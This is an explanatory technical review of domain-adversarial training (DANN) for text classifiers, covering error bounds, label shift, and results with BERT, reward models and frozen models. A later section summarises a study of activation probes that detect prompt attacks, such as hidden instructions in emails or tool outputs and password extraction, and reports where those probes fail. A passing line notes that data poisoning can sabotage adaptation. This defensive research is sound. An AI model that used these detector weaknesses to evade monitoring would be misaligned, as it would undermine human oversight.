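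They ignored $J$ in that test, arguing that it is small for reviews because a single classifier that gives positive weight to every word of praise and negative weight to every word of complaint would probably do well on all products. That argument is reasonable for word counts, which training doesn't change, but DANN changes the encoder during training, which also changes $J$.

### How the joint error can grow

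Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, explain the direction of the change. They start with a set of complete classifiers, each made of an encoder and a head. Fixing one encoder leaves only the classifiers that use it. There are then fewer pairs to compare, so the largest disagreement gap cannot increase. There are also fewer candidates for the best joint classifier, so $J$ cannot decrease.

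*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which matching representations can raise target error to 100%. Suppose each review is a single number. Book reviews are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are positive. Electronics reviews are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are positive. The rule "positive if between −0.5 and 1.5" makes no mistakes in either domain.

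If the encoder adds 1 to every book review and subtracts 1 from every electronics review, both domains are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no discriminator can do better than chance. But positive book reviews now lie above 0.5 and positive electronics reviews below it. At any point, a head that is right about one domain is wrong about the other, so every head's two error rates sum to 1, and a head that classifies every book review correctly gets every electronics review wrong.

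| Classifiers that answer "positive" inside one interval | Before encoding | After encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0 | 0 |
| Half the divergence | 1 | 0 |
| Joint error $J$ | 0 | 1 |
| Upper limit on target error | 1 | 1 |
| Actual target error | 0 | 1 |

With this encoder, the upper limit on target error now comes entirely from the joint error, which the shop can't estimate, instead of from the divergence, which it can. *DIRL* (2020), a paper on adapting robots from simulation to the real world, calls this failure "cross label matching".

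A complete swap is probably rare with a pretrained encoder, which already places "excellent headphones" fairly close to "excellent novel". Partial swaps are more plausible, and an attacker can also cause them. *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (2021) describes ways to tamper with training data so that adaptation methods learn a representation with a high target error.

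### Domains that do not overlap

Johansson and colleagues give a second example, in which the researcher cannot tell the correct encoder from the disastrous one. In a version adapted to the shop, happy book buyers write long reviews and unhappy ones write short reviews, while electronics buyers do the opposite. Half the reviews in each domain are positive.

One encoder keeps only a review's length, and another keeps only its tone. In both domains, half the reviews are long and half are favourable in tone, so each encoder matches the domains perfectly. With either encoder, a head can classify every book review correctly. On electronics reviews, the head that uses tone is still always right, but the head that uses length is always wrong. The labelling rule is the same for both products, so this is covariate shift, and a perfect representation exists. Even so, DANN's objective doesn't distinguish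 between the two encoders, and no other method could do so using only labelled book reviews and unlabelled electronics reviews.

The problem is a lack of overlap, since the shop has never seen a long complaint about a book or a short rave about one. The *support* of a domain is the set of texts that can occur in it. When the source support covers the target support and both domains share a labelling rule, weighting each source text by how much more common it is in the target gives the right answer with enough data. Outside the source support, the researcher has to rely on an assumption about how the labels carry over.

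Real text domains hardly overlap, since almost no electronics review could pass as a book review, but adaptation can still work. Johansson and colleagues mention a standard image task, adapting a classifier from black-and-white handwritten digits to the same kind of digits over colour photographs. No colour image can occur in the source data, yet training with unlabelled target images raises accuracy from over 55% to over 80%. A good shared representation must therefore exist for this task, and training finds a decent approximation to it.

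They propose a different bound, which penalises only regions where target vectors occur but source vectors are scarce. It also contains a term for information that the encoder discards and that matters more in the target than in the source, such as tone in the length example. Like $J$, this term can't be observed without target labels. An encoder that loses no information makes the term zero, but it can't increase the overlap.

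### When one domain has more positive reviews

Matched representations have another cost, which applies even if no classes are swapped. Suppose half the book reviews are positive and 90% of the electronics reviews are. If the vectors have the same distribution in both domains, any head will call the same share of reviews positive in both. Call that share $q$. The error on books is at least $|q - 0.5|$, because every mismatch between the predicted share and the true share costs at least that many mistakes. The error on electronics is at least $|0.9 - q|$. Whatever the value of $q$,

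$$R_S(h) + R_T(h) \;\ge\; |q - 0.5| + |0.9 - q| \;\ge\; 0.4 .$$

A head that is perfect on books has $q = 0.5$, so it gets at least 40% of electronics reviews wrong. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved the general form in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, which studies fairness between demographic groups. They showed that when a classifier gives two groups positive predictions at the same rate, its error rates on them sum to at least the difference between the groups' actual proportions of positives. Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019) proved the case where the classifier makes no errors on the source domain in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*.

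With the shop's own shares, 50% and about 80%, a classifier that matched the representations perfectly and made no errors on books would misclassify at least 30% of electronics reviews. That is more than twice the error rate of unadapted BERT on balanced reviews.

No real encoder matches the domains perfectly, and the penalty shrinks as the match gets worse. A label head can itself serve as a domain classifier, by guessing "electronics" whenever it predicts "positive". If its predicted rates differ by $g$ between the domains, its domain error is $(1-g)/2$. So if the best possible domain classifier has error $\epsilon$, then $g$ is at most $1 - 2\epsilon$, which is half the A-distance, and

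$$R_S(h) + R_T(h) \;\ge\; |\,p_S(y{=}1) - p_T(y{=}1)\,| - (1 - 2\epsilon).$$

With rates of 50% and 90% and a domain error of 40%, the two errors must sum to at least 0.2.

Zhao and colleagues measure the differences with the Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Their lower bound is

$$R_S(h) + R_T(h) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big( d_{JS}(p_S(y),\, p_T(y)) - d_{JS}(p_S(z),\, p_T(z)) \Big)^2 ,$$

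provided that the class shares differ by at least as much as the vectors do. The proof follows a chain from the true labels of one domain to the predictions on it, then to the predictions on the other domain, then to that domain's true labels. Each label-to-prediction step is at most the square root of an error rate. The step between the two sets of predictions is at most the distance between the vectors, because a head can't add information about the domain.

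The formula often gives a loose bound. For class shares of 50% and 90% with perfectly matched vectors, it gives about 0.07, while the direct argument gives 0.4. In Zhao and colleagues' swapped-class example, it gives 0 because both domains are half positive, although the source and target errors actually sum to 1. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't the tightest bound possible. However, it holds for every algorithm, including those with separate source and target encoders, such as ADDA. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that, when class shares differ, better alignment means a worse joint error.

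DANN experiments on digit images fit this. Zhao and colleagues adapted between three collections with different shares of each digit. Target accuracy rose steeply in fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. Johansson and colleagues used one collection as both source and target and removed some digits from the target. Ordinary training should have been enough, since the source still covered everything in the target, but DANN got steadily worse as they removed more digits. When the target had photographic backgrounds, DANN did better than source-only training if only a few digits were missing, but lost that advantage as more were removed.

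Johansson and colleagues also froze DANN's encoder and trained a new head on target labels. The resulting classifier did almost as well as a model trained entirely on labelled target data. The encoder had kept the information about the digits, but the old head misclassified them. If the same holds for text, a shop that can pay for some electronics labels may need to retrain only the head.

### Matching by class

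One remedy is to match positive book reviews with positive electronics reviews and negative with negative. This prevents the classes from being swapped and allows their proportions to differ between the two domains. The obstacle is that the electronics reviews have no labels.

CDAN uses the label head's predictions instead. Its discriminator receives one copy of the vector $z$ for each class, multiplied by the head's probability for that class. If the head assigns a review a 95% probability of being positive, the review reaches the discriminator almost entirely through the "positive" copy, and the discriminator compares it mainly with positive book reviews.

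CDAN only works if most predictions on electronics reviews are right to begin with. If the encoder has swapped the classes, the predictions are swapped too, and CDAN can't correct the error. CDAN also doesn't solve the problem of unequal class shares. The copies carry information about how often the head predicts each class, so the discriminator can learn that target reviews are usually "positive", and gradient reversal then pushes the encoder to make the rates match across domains. Still, CDAN outperformed DANN in Kaloga and Kodrasi's speech experiments, which suggests that predicted labels can be good enough to help.

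### Matching less strictly

Wu and colleagues relax the goal. The target vectors only have to fall where there are source vectors, and they may be denser there, up to a limit:

$$\frac{p_T(z)}{p_S(z)} \le 1 + \beta \quad \text{for all } z .$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives exact matching again. When 50% of source reviews and 90% of target reviews are positive, a perfect classifier for both domains becomes possible at $\beta = 0.8$. Target reviews are then 1.8 times as dense as source reviews in the positive region ($0.9/0.5$) and 0.2 times as dense in the negative region ($0.1/0.5$).

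A critic can enforce the limit if its scores are kept at or above zero and its average source score is multiplied by $1+\beta$ before being subtracted from its average target score. While the density ratio stays within the limit, this difference can't exceed 0, so the encoder isn't penalized.

Choosing $\beta$ requires a rough estimate of the target's class shares. If $\beta$ is too small, the forced errors return. Increasing it lets source errors add more to the target error, because the looser match can add up to $\beta$ times the source error, or 4 percentage points when the source error is 5% and $\beta = 0.8$. Wu and colleagues report that looser matching gives better target accuracy than exact matching under label shift, and similar accuracy without it.

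Wu and colleagues acknowledge that relaxed matching can still swap the classes. Their guarantee therefore also assumes that the encoder maps similar inputs to similar vectors, and that the classes form connected, well-separated regions. For reviews, this would mean that a series of small changes could turn praise for a book into praise for headphones without producing a complaint along the way, which is plausible but hard to check.

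### Reweighting the source reviews

The shop could also keep exact matching but reweight the book reviews that the discriminator compares with the electronics reviews. If the shop knew that 90% of electronics reviews were positive, it could give each positive book review a weight of 1.8 in the domain loss and each negative one a weight of 0.2. The weighted book reviews would then be 90% positive too, and matching would no longer force any errors.

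The weights have to come from unlabelled data. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (2023) describes the usual estimate, which compares the classifier's predictions on the target with its known mistakes on the source. Suppose the classifier recognises 90% of positive book reviews and 80% of negative ones, and calls 83% of electronics reviews positive. Writing $w_+$ and $w_-$ for the class weights,

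$$\begin{aligned} 0.45\,w_+ + 0.10\,w_- &= 0.83 \\ 0.05\,w_+ + 0.40\,w_- &= 0.17 \end{aligned} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad w_+ = 1.8,\; w_- = 0.2 .$$

Each number on the left is the share of book reviews with a particular combination of true and predicted class. For instance, 0.10 of the reviews are negative but predicted positive.

The calculation assumes that the classifier has the same error rates within each class on electronics reviews as on book reviews, which follows if texts within a class look the same in both domains. If they did, the shop would have little need to adapt. Suppose the classifier recognises only 70% of positive electronics reviews, because their vocabulary differs from that of book reviews. It then labels 65% of electronics reviews positive, the same equations give $w_+ \approx 1.29$, and the shop concludes that 64% are positive when 90% are. Matching to that estimate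 would leave a gap of 26 points. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* therefore applies the estimate to learned features that have the same distribution within each class across domains, not to the raw inputs. DANN is supposed to produce such features, so the weights and the alignment depend on each other.

Kharuk (2026), in *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics*, avoids this circularity by updating both during training. His network estimates the energy of simulated cosmic-ray showers, which is a number rather than a class. When the simulated and target energies had different distributions, DANN shifted the network's target estimates towards the simulated distribution. He reweighted the simulated events in the adversarial loss so that the network's estimates of the two distributions matched, which left the discriminator to act on the other differences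 between the domains.

### When the link between origin and label changes

Label shift is worst for DANN when a text's origin nearly determines its label, as in some collections of prompt attacks (inputs written to make a language model break its rules), where the attacks and harmless texts come from different datasets. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such a link is strong in training but reversed in the test data. They fine-tuned BERT on texts from two origins, with labels for both, so this is not unsupervised adaptation. In training, 20% of texts from one origin and 80% from the other were labeled positive, and these shares were swapped in the test data. A model that guessed the label from the origin would be right 80% of the time in training and 20% in the test.

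Three of the datasets combined texts from different places, such as clinical notes from two institutions. In another three, all the texts came from one collection, and the "origin" was an attribute, such as the patient's sex or whether a passage came from fiction. The table gives the lowest accuracy on any group of texts, averaged over the three datasets of each type.

| Training method | Different places | Different attributes |
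|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| DANN | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| CDANN (the discriminator also receives the true label) | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Repeating texts until origin and label are unrelated | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Discarding texts until origin and label are unrelated | 0.65 | 0.62 |

Adversarial training (DANN) didn't help on average, and discarding some of the data worked much better. On online comments labelled for hate speech, worst-group accuracy was 0.51 with ordinary training, 0.45 with DANN and 0.72 after discarding texts. DANN's shortfall on individual datasets was mostly within the variation between five runs, so the evidence that it fails to help is stronger than the evidence that it does harm.

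The lower bound explains why DANN struggles here. With true rates of 20% and 80%, a perfectly matched representation forces the error rates on the two origins to sum to at least 0.6, even on the training data. Discarding texts until both origins have the same share of positives lowers that minimum to 0. The settings Tan and colleagues used for DANN also suggest that the label loss and the discriminator conflict. They chose the settings by random search, scored on validation data that had the same correlation as the training data. For the dataset with fiction passages, the best-scoring discriminator weight was below 0.05, from a range that went up to 100, so DANN was close to ordinary fine-tuning there.

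CDANN's failure is more surprising, since it was trained with the true labels to hide the origin among texts with the same label, which is the right goal. Tan and colleagues suggest that the features for label and origin may not be separable in text. They also warn, citing earlier work, that adversarial training can make a model less robust when a spurious correlation changes, because a classifier trained to predict the origin also picks up features of the label. They tested only one direction of reversal and two origins at a time.

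## What discriminator training has done for pretrained text classifiers

The early DANN results on reviews came from small networks that took word counts as input. From 2020, researchers attached the discriminator to BERT and similar models instead. An unadapted BERT already classifies about nine in ten reviews correctly in a product category absent from its training data, so a discriminator has little error left to remove. It can also do more damage than before, because the reversed gradient now changes an encoder pretrained on a huge amount of text.

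### The first tests with BERT

Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Transformer Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, trained on labelled reviews from three product categories of the two-class Amazon benchmark and tested on the fourth, using each category as the test set in turn. They updated all the weights of their main model, DistilBERT. The discriminator also received the 2,000 test reviews without their labels, so the setting was transductive. Over five runs, plain DistilBERT averaged 89.5% accuracy, compared with 89.3% with a discriminator on its sixth and last layer and 89.6% with one on the third. Over three runs with the full BERT, the plain model averaged 91.0% and the two adversarial versions 90.6% and 90.8%.

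They repeated the comparison on rumour detection, using 5,802 tweets about five news events. BERT's F1 was 63.3 without a discriminator, 62.5 with one on the last layer and 62.8 with one on the fourth. F1 on individual events changed much more than the average did. On tweets about the Germanwings plane crash, the last-layer discriminator lowered F1 from 68.3 to 62.5, and the fourth-layer one raised it to 71.0. With only three runs, those differences may be mostly noise.

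Wright and Augenstein's plots of DistilBERT's last layer show that the discriminator changed the representations slightly for reviews and more clearly for rumours, where the vectors became less spread out. F1 on the plotted rumour event still fell slightly. Wright and Augenstein concluded that large pretrained models are already fairly robust across domains, and one of their side experiments supports this. They trained a separate model on each product category and compared the models' predictions on unseen reviews. DistilBERT models trained on different products agreed with each other far more than convolutional networks did, so there was less difference between domains for any method to exploit.

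Wright and Augenstein gave the domain loss a weight of 0.003, in line with earlier work on smaller networks, while the usual schedule for $\lambda$ ends at 1. Their result is good evidence that an adversarial loss with a small weight does little, but it doesn't show what one with a large weight would do.

### When DANN did worse than no adaptation

In *UDALM*, Karouzos, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2021) fine-tuned BERT on all twelve domain pairs of the Amazon benchmark. They kept a fifth of the labelled source reviews and a fifth of the unlabelled target reviews for validation, and used the labelled target reviews only for testing. For DANN, they tried weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and a rising schedule, and reported results for the best, 0.01. Over five runs, DANN's mean accuracy was 87.68%, against 89.93% for the source-only baseline, and it was worse on all twelve pairs. From books to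 electronics, the shop's case, accuracy was 86.91% with DANN and 90.51% with the baseline.

The comparison was generous to DANN, because Karouzos and colleagues started it from a BERT model that they had pretrained further on the unlabelled target reviews. They used *masked language modelling*, which hides 15% of the tokens and trains the model to predict them. This extra pretraining followed by ordinary fine-tuning on the source labels reached 90.78%, and adding the discriminator lowered this by 3.1 points.

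Their own method, UDALM, keeps the masked language modelling going during fine-tuning. Each batch holds 4 labelled source reviews and 32 unlabelled target reviews, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_y(\text{source}) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}}(\text{target}), \qquad \alpha = \tfrac{4}{36} .$$

It reached 91.74%, with a smaller spread between runs than any of the other three. The method has no adversary, so it has no adversarial weight to tune. With DANN, Karouzos and colleagues had to retune that weight whenever they changed the amount of target text.

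Karouzos and colleagues attribute part of DANN's weaker results to a shortcut that lets the encoder raise the domain loss without mixing the domains. The encoder can move the book vectors to where the discriminator places electronics reviews, and the electronics vectors to where it places books. A discriminator at chance has a loss of 0.69 per review, whereas one that assigns 99% probability to the wrong domain has a loss of 4.6. They saw this flipping in their runs, and only extensive tuning reduced it.

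A flip should not last if the discriminator keeps training, because the discriminator can relearn which side is which, and then the encoder can flip again. This cycle is the same as the spiral in the toy model of training. Repeated flipping would also explain why DANN's results varied more than the baseline's, with a standard deviation of 1.53 points against 0.65.

Karouzos and colleagues also checked whether closer domains meant fewer errors. They trained a domain classifier on 2,000 vectors from each domain and computed the proxy A-distance. DANN and continued pretraining lowered the distance by similar amounts, but accuracy fell with DANN and rose with continued pretraining. UDALM hardly lowered the distance and was the most accurate. Target error followed source error rather than domain distance, and DANN also did worse than the others on source reviews. This is useful to the shop because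 it can measure source error on books with the labels it already has.

### Two adversarial methods that beat plain BERT

Du and colleagues' DAAT (2020) combines both ideas. It continues BERT's pretraining on target text, with an added task of telling the domains apart, and then trains against a discriminator. Karouzos and colleagues list its mean accuracy on the twelve pairs as 90.12%, which is 0.19 points above their own source-only BERT. A gap that small means little when the results come from two groups' code. DAAT is ahead on six pairs, by up to 3.3 points (kitchen to DVDs), and behind on the other six, by up to 3.8 (books to kitchen). It also scores slightly below continued pretraining without a discriminator, so the masked language modelling may account for any gain.

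Ryu and Lee's distillation method has better support, because they ran every method themselves on thirty pairs drawn from six domains: four Amazon categories, airline reviews and IMDb film reviews. They tested BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer pretraining on more text. All methods used 1,600 unlabelled target reviews, and each adapted score is a mean over five runs.

| Mean accuracy, 30 pairs | Source only | DANN | Adversary with distillation |
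|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 81.9% | 81.3% | 83.2% |
| BERT | 83.3% | 82.7% | 84.9% |
| RoBERTa | 86.8% | 85.7% | 88.0% |

DANN lowered accuracy on average with all three models. With BERT, DANN was significantly better than the baseline on 3 of the 30 pairs, while the distillation method was significantly better than the baseline on 21.

On the twelve pairs of Amazon categories, where unadapted BERT averaged 85.9%, DANN lost 1.5 points and the distillation method gained 0.6. On the ten harder pairs involving airline reviews, where unadapted BERT averaged 80.8%, DANN gained about half a point and the distillation method about 2.8. An adversary seems to help when the baseline is poor and mostly lowers accuracy when it is good.

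The discriminator's contribution to the distillation method's gains is less clear. Ryu and Lee did not report a run with distillation but no discriminator. Their method also trains in two stages, with a second-stage learning rate one-fifth of DANN's. When they replaced the distillation loss with ordinary source labels, mean accuracy with BERT was still 84.2%. So the separate second stage, with its lower learning rate, probably explains part of the improvement.

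Comparing results across these papers is risky because their source-only BERT baselines differ by almost five points for books to electronics, which is more than the average effect of any method in these two studies. The baseline scores 85.7% in Ryu and Lee, 87.18% in Long and colleagues and 90.51% in Karouzos and colleagues. Ryu and Lee cut reviews off at 128 tokens and Karouzos and colleagues at 512, which may explain some of the difference.

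### A discriminator as a regulariser

Researchers can also use a discriminator when they have no new domain to adapt to. *Domain Adversarial Fine-Tuning as an Effective Regularizer* (Vernikos, Margatina and colleagues, 2020) introduces AFTER, a method meant to stop fine-tuning from erasing general knowledge that BERT gained in pretraining. AFTER adds unlabelled text from an unrelated domain and uses gradient reversal to train the encoder so that a discriminator can't distinguish this text from the task's own data. The test data come from the same domain as the labelled training data, so AFTER is a *regulariser*, meant to reduce overfitting, rather than a form of domain adaptation.

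The tests used four tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of English language understanding, with five runs per setting. The extra text came from one of five sources: news, electronics reviews, European parliamentary proceedings, medical papers or maths questions. With the best source, BERT's accuracy rose from 85.4% to 87.5% at recognising paraphrases, from 92.0% to 92.6% at classifying sentiment, and from 64.3% to 64.8% at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its score for judging whether a sentence is grammatical rose from 55.5 to 57.3.

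These gains are probably too high. Vernikos and colleagues tuned the adversarial weight on the same validation data they used to report scores, and choosing the best of five sources also raises the gains. Averaged over all five sources, scores rise by 1.5 points for paraphrases, 0.4 for sentiment and 0.8 for grammar, and fall by 0.5 on the fourth task.

The most interesting control for AFTER reverses the sign of the adversarial weight, so that the encoder helps the discriminator separate the domains. With news as the extra text, this still raised the paraphrase score to 86.7% and the grammar score to 56.5, although it should have lowered them if AFTER worked by hiding the domain. Each increase was more than half of AFTER's gain on that task. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training on a second task, or from having one more setting to tune.

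### Reward models with a Wasserstein critic

More recent work includes a clearer success with a different kind of classifier, the *reward model*, which scores a language model's answers. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers in which people marked the better one, then use its scores to train the language model. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, adapted a reward model to domains where nobody had marked any answers.

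They fine-tuned Gemma-2b, a small open model from Google, using LoRA. They added one head for the reward $r$ and a critic that measures the Wasserstein distance, with the slope penalty that Shen and colleagues use. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, the label loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big),$$

which falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. The critic compares labelled source answers with unlabelled target answers, and the model trains to shrink the distance between them. The results below are averages over three runs, and over several datasets in all but the last row.

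| Source and target | Source only | Source, plus next-word prediction on target text | With critic | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese (accuracy) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Formal rewrites to raw Reddit posts (accuracy) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Ten labelled safety examples to the full collection (accuracy) | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
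| Fragments of student essays to full essays (rank correlation with human marks) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

Across languages, training with the critic worked as well as training on target labels. Next-word prediction, the nearest equivalent of UDALM for this kind of model, helped only on the essays. Wu and Choudhury suggest that the base model had already been pretrained on plenty of noisy internet text, so training on more of it taught the model nothing about preferences.

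The design of these tests favours matching. The Korean, Thai and Chinese posts are machine translations of posts from the English collection, the formal posts are rewrites of the raw ones, and the ten safety examples come from the same collection as the target. In all three settings, the two domains contain much the same content, and preferred and rejected answers should be about equally common in both. The critic then removes language or tone, which has little to do with which answer people prefer. In the essay test, the two domains are not matched in this way, and the critic closed only a small part of the gap to a model with target labels.

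Wu and Choudhury also prove a bound. If $K$ is the steepest slope of the reward model and $W_1$ the Wasserstein distance between the domains, then

$$R_T \;\le\; R_S + \tfrac{K}{2}\, W_1 ,$$

where $R$ is the average probability that the reward model gives to the wrong answer of a pair. Unlike the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, it has no joint-error term, because it assumes that one true reward function applies to both domains. Training on representations can break that assumption, as Wu and Choudhury themselves explain with a puzzle in which the model must pick the odd item out of five. If the source puzzles hide a vegetable among fruits and the target puzzles hide a fruit among vegetables, the model can align fruits with vegetables and learn "not fruit". It is then right on the source and wrong on the target, with the domains perfectly matched.

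Wu and Choudhury also used the method during reinforcement learning. As a language model trains against a reward model, its answers drift away from those that people rated. After every round, the researchers treated the newest answers as an unlabelled target domain and adapted the reward model to them. On a test of whether the language model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, it improved faster than one trained with a fixed reward model.

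### Frozen models and financial news

The studies so far all changed the pretrained model's weights or added LoRA adapters. In their July 2026 study, Tran and colleagues froze the model and trained only a small network on its output. The labelled data were 71,880 Yelp and Amazon reviews, and the target texts, used without labels, were film-review sentences and financial news. They ran each method only once, except those using the largest model.

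On film reviews, DANN changed F1 by between −0.018 and +0.001 across four models, so it gave no useful gain. The main result is on financial news, where FinBERT, a BERT with further training on financial text, scored 0.902 without adaptation and 0.796 with DANN. Tran and colleagues argue that gradient reversal made the small network suppress whatever distinguishes financial text from reviews, which is what makes FinBERT valuable.

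That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The financial test set has 93 sentences, so the loss amounts to about ten of them. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), another alignment method, which matches the two sets of vectors without a discriminator, raised FinBERT's score to 0.923. If hiding the domain were the whole problem, MMD should have lowered the score too. The baseline score may also be inflated. Dogu Araci, who developed FinBERT in 2019, fine-tuned it on the same collection of financial sentences, so the released version may have been trained on the test sentences and their labels.

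Among the smaller general models, DANN raised the F1 of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen embedding model from 0.309 to 0.389, but it may only have switched the model from one constant answer to another. Because 61% of the test sentences are positive, a classifier that labels everything positive scores 0.38, and one that labels everything negative scores 0.28. The gain for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 0.632 to 0.708, is more believable, though it amounts to about seven test sentences in one run.

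### From reviews to tweets

The evidence for DANN's mixed record in domain generalisation comes mainly from a May 2026 paper by Harkare and colleagues. They trained RoBERTa on three of four collections (film reviews, Amazon reviews, hotel reviews and Sentiment140 tweets) and tested it on the fourth, using 10,000 training texts per collection and averaging eight runs. For each method, they report the gap between F1 on the source collections and F1 on the held-out one. DANN's gap was 0.018 to 0.025 when a review collection was held out and 0.264 when the tweets were.

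A small gap between source and target F1 doesn't show that a classifier is good, because the gap also shrinks when source F1 falls. For Amazon reviews, DANN's target F1 (0.941) was higher than its source F1 (0.917), since the sources included hard-to-classify tweets. Comparing DANN with ordinary training on the same three sources would be more informative, but Harkare and colleagues report plain RoBERTa's results only for one source at a time.

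| Held-out collection | DANN, three sources | Plain RoBERTa, best single source |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.903 | 0.909 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.941 | 0.938 |
| Hotel reviews | 0.893 | 0.905 |
| Tweets | 0.688 | 0.710 |

Plain RoBERTa with a third of the data did better in three of four cases. The best source can only be picked in hindsight, so the comparison somewhat favors plain RoBERTa. Still, it gives no evidence that the discriminator helped, even among reviews.

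The failure on tweets isn't specific to DANN. Three other domain-generalisation methods in the study scored between 0.703 and 0.707, and DANN's results varied by 0.036 between runs. Harkare and colleagues explain DANN's failure by arguing that tweets differ so obviously from reviews in length, vocabulary and formality that the domain classifier can rely on these cues alone, so the encoder learns to hide them without learning anything about sentiment. This can't be right for their own experiment, because when tweets were the held-out collection, the discriminator compared only film, Amazon and hotel reviews. When tweets were among the sources, DANN's gaps were small. A simpler explanation is that training an encoder to make three kinds of review look alike need not make it any better at handling tweets.

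### Probes for prompt attacks

The most detailed 2026 study of held-out domains, *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), concerns prompt attacks. Fomin collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include direct harmful requests, attempts to talk a model out of its rules, instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs, and attempts to extract a secret password. The harmless prompts include company emails and ordinary questions to an assistant. Two of the datasets share a task and system prompt, so Fomin merged them for testing. Of the resulting 17, six contain only attacks, five only harmless prompts, and six both.

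Fomin's classifier was a probe, a logistic regression trained on the last-layer activations of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the end of the user's message. In five-fold cross-validation, where every dataset appears in both the training and the test parts, the probe's AUC (the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt) was 0.996. When Fomin left out each dataset in turn, trained on the rest and tested on the missing one, the AUC fell to 0.912.

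The drop was 8.0 points with Google's Gemma-3-27B and about 16 with two small Qwen models. The drop also varied a lot between datasets. The Llama probe correctly classified 96.7% of one held-out mixed dataset but 69.1% of another. When that second dataset was part of training, the probe had reached 94.5% on its test split. The probe caught only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used collection. On InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in tool outputs, the Llama probe caught 98.9%, while a probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

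The probe likely scored high in cross-validation because it could learn where a prompt came from. A classifier trained on the same activations identified which of 18 datasets a prompt came from with 89.1% accuracy. If all prompts in a dataset are attacks, any sign of that dataset's formatting predicts the label perfectly. But single-class datasets don't fully explain the high score, because held-out accuracy was still 12.5 points lower than in cross-validation on five datasets with a fair mix of both classes.

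Fomin tried seven remedies, including DANN with the dataset as the domain label. This was domain generalisation, because training used no data from the held-out dataset, not even unlabelled examples. Fomin also kept the language model frozen.

DANN raised overall accuracy on the held-out datasets by 0.4 points. Accuracy rose 13 points on BIPIA, a collection of attacks placed in emails, code and tables, but fell 9 points on Mosscap, the password attacks. BIPIA and Mosscap make up 14% and 10% of all prompts. If the overall figure weights datasets by size, as Fomin's main averages do, those two alone would have added about a point, so accuracy on the other 15 datasets combined must have fallen. Fomin found no settings that both improved overall accuracy and gave stable results across random seeds, but did not search exhaustively or claim that none exist.

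DANN cannot work on single-class datasets, because making a dataset of only attacks look like a dataset of only harmless emails removes the information needed to tell the two classes apart. By the label-shift argument, a perfect match would force the two error rates to sum to at least 1. Using a discriminator here would first require datasets that contain both classes.

Fomin tested more directly whether signs of the dataset and signs of an attack share the same part of the representation. Before training the probe, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best predict the dataset. Overall accuracy fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02. Again, accuracy changed much more on individual datasets, rising 21.4 points on a set of email attacks and falling 34.4 on InjecAgent. About 9.2% of the length of the probe's weight vector lay within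 those 16 directions, against 0.4% expected by chance, so the two kinds of signs partially overlap.

Most of the other remedies didn't help. Giving small datasets more weight lowered performance by 0.5 to 1 point, and balancing the kinds of attack lowered it by 0.8. Fomin also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Of the 50 features with the most weight in the Llama probe, 14 lost at least half their weight when a particular dataset was missing. Deleting all 14 changed the mean AUC on the mixed datasets by 0.1 points, presumably because other features carry the same information. With Gemma-3-27B, deleting 22 such features raised overall accuracy by 0.7 points. This was more than DANN achieved and the only consistent gain among the seven remedies, but it was far too small to close the gap.

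Even the held-out test may be too easy. When Fomin left out whole categories of attack instead of single datasets, detection of direct harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because the two datasets in that category resemble each other. A probe will probably score below 0.912 on a new kind of attack.

### The figures side by side

The table puts the main results on a scale of 0 to 100. Scores are comparable only within a row.

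| Study | Model, and what was trained | Test | Target text in training | Without discriminator | With discriminator | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and Augenstein | DistilBERT, all weights | Held-out Amazon category, accuracy | yes | 89.5 | 89.3 to 89.6 | 5 |
| Wright and Augenstein | BERT, all weights | Rumours on Twitter, F1 | yes | 63.3 | 62.5 to 62.8 | 3 |
| Karouzos and colleagues | BERT, all weights | 12 Amazon pairs, accuracy | yes | 89.9 | 87.7 | 5 |
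| Ryu and Lee, DANN | BERT, all weights | 30 review pairs, accuracy | yes | 83.3 | 82.7 | 5 |
| Ryu and Lee, distillation | BERT, all weights | 30 review pairs, accuracy | yes | 83.3 | 84.9 | 5 |
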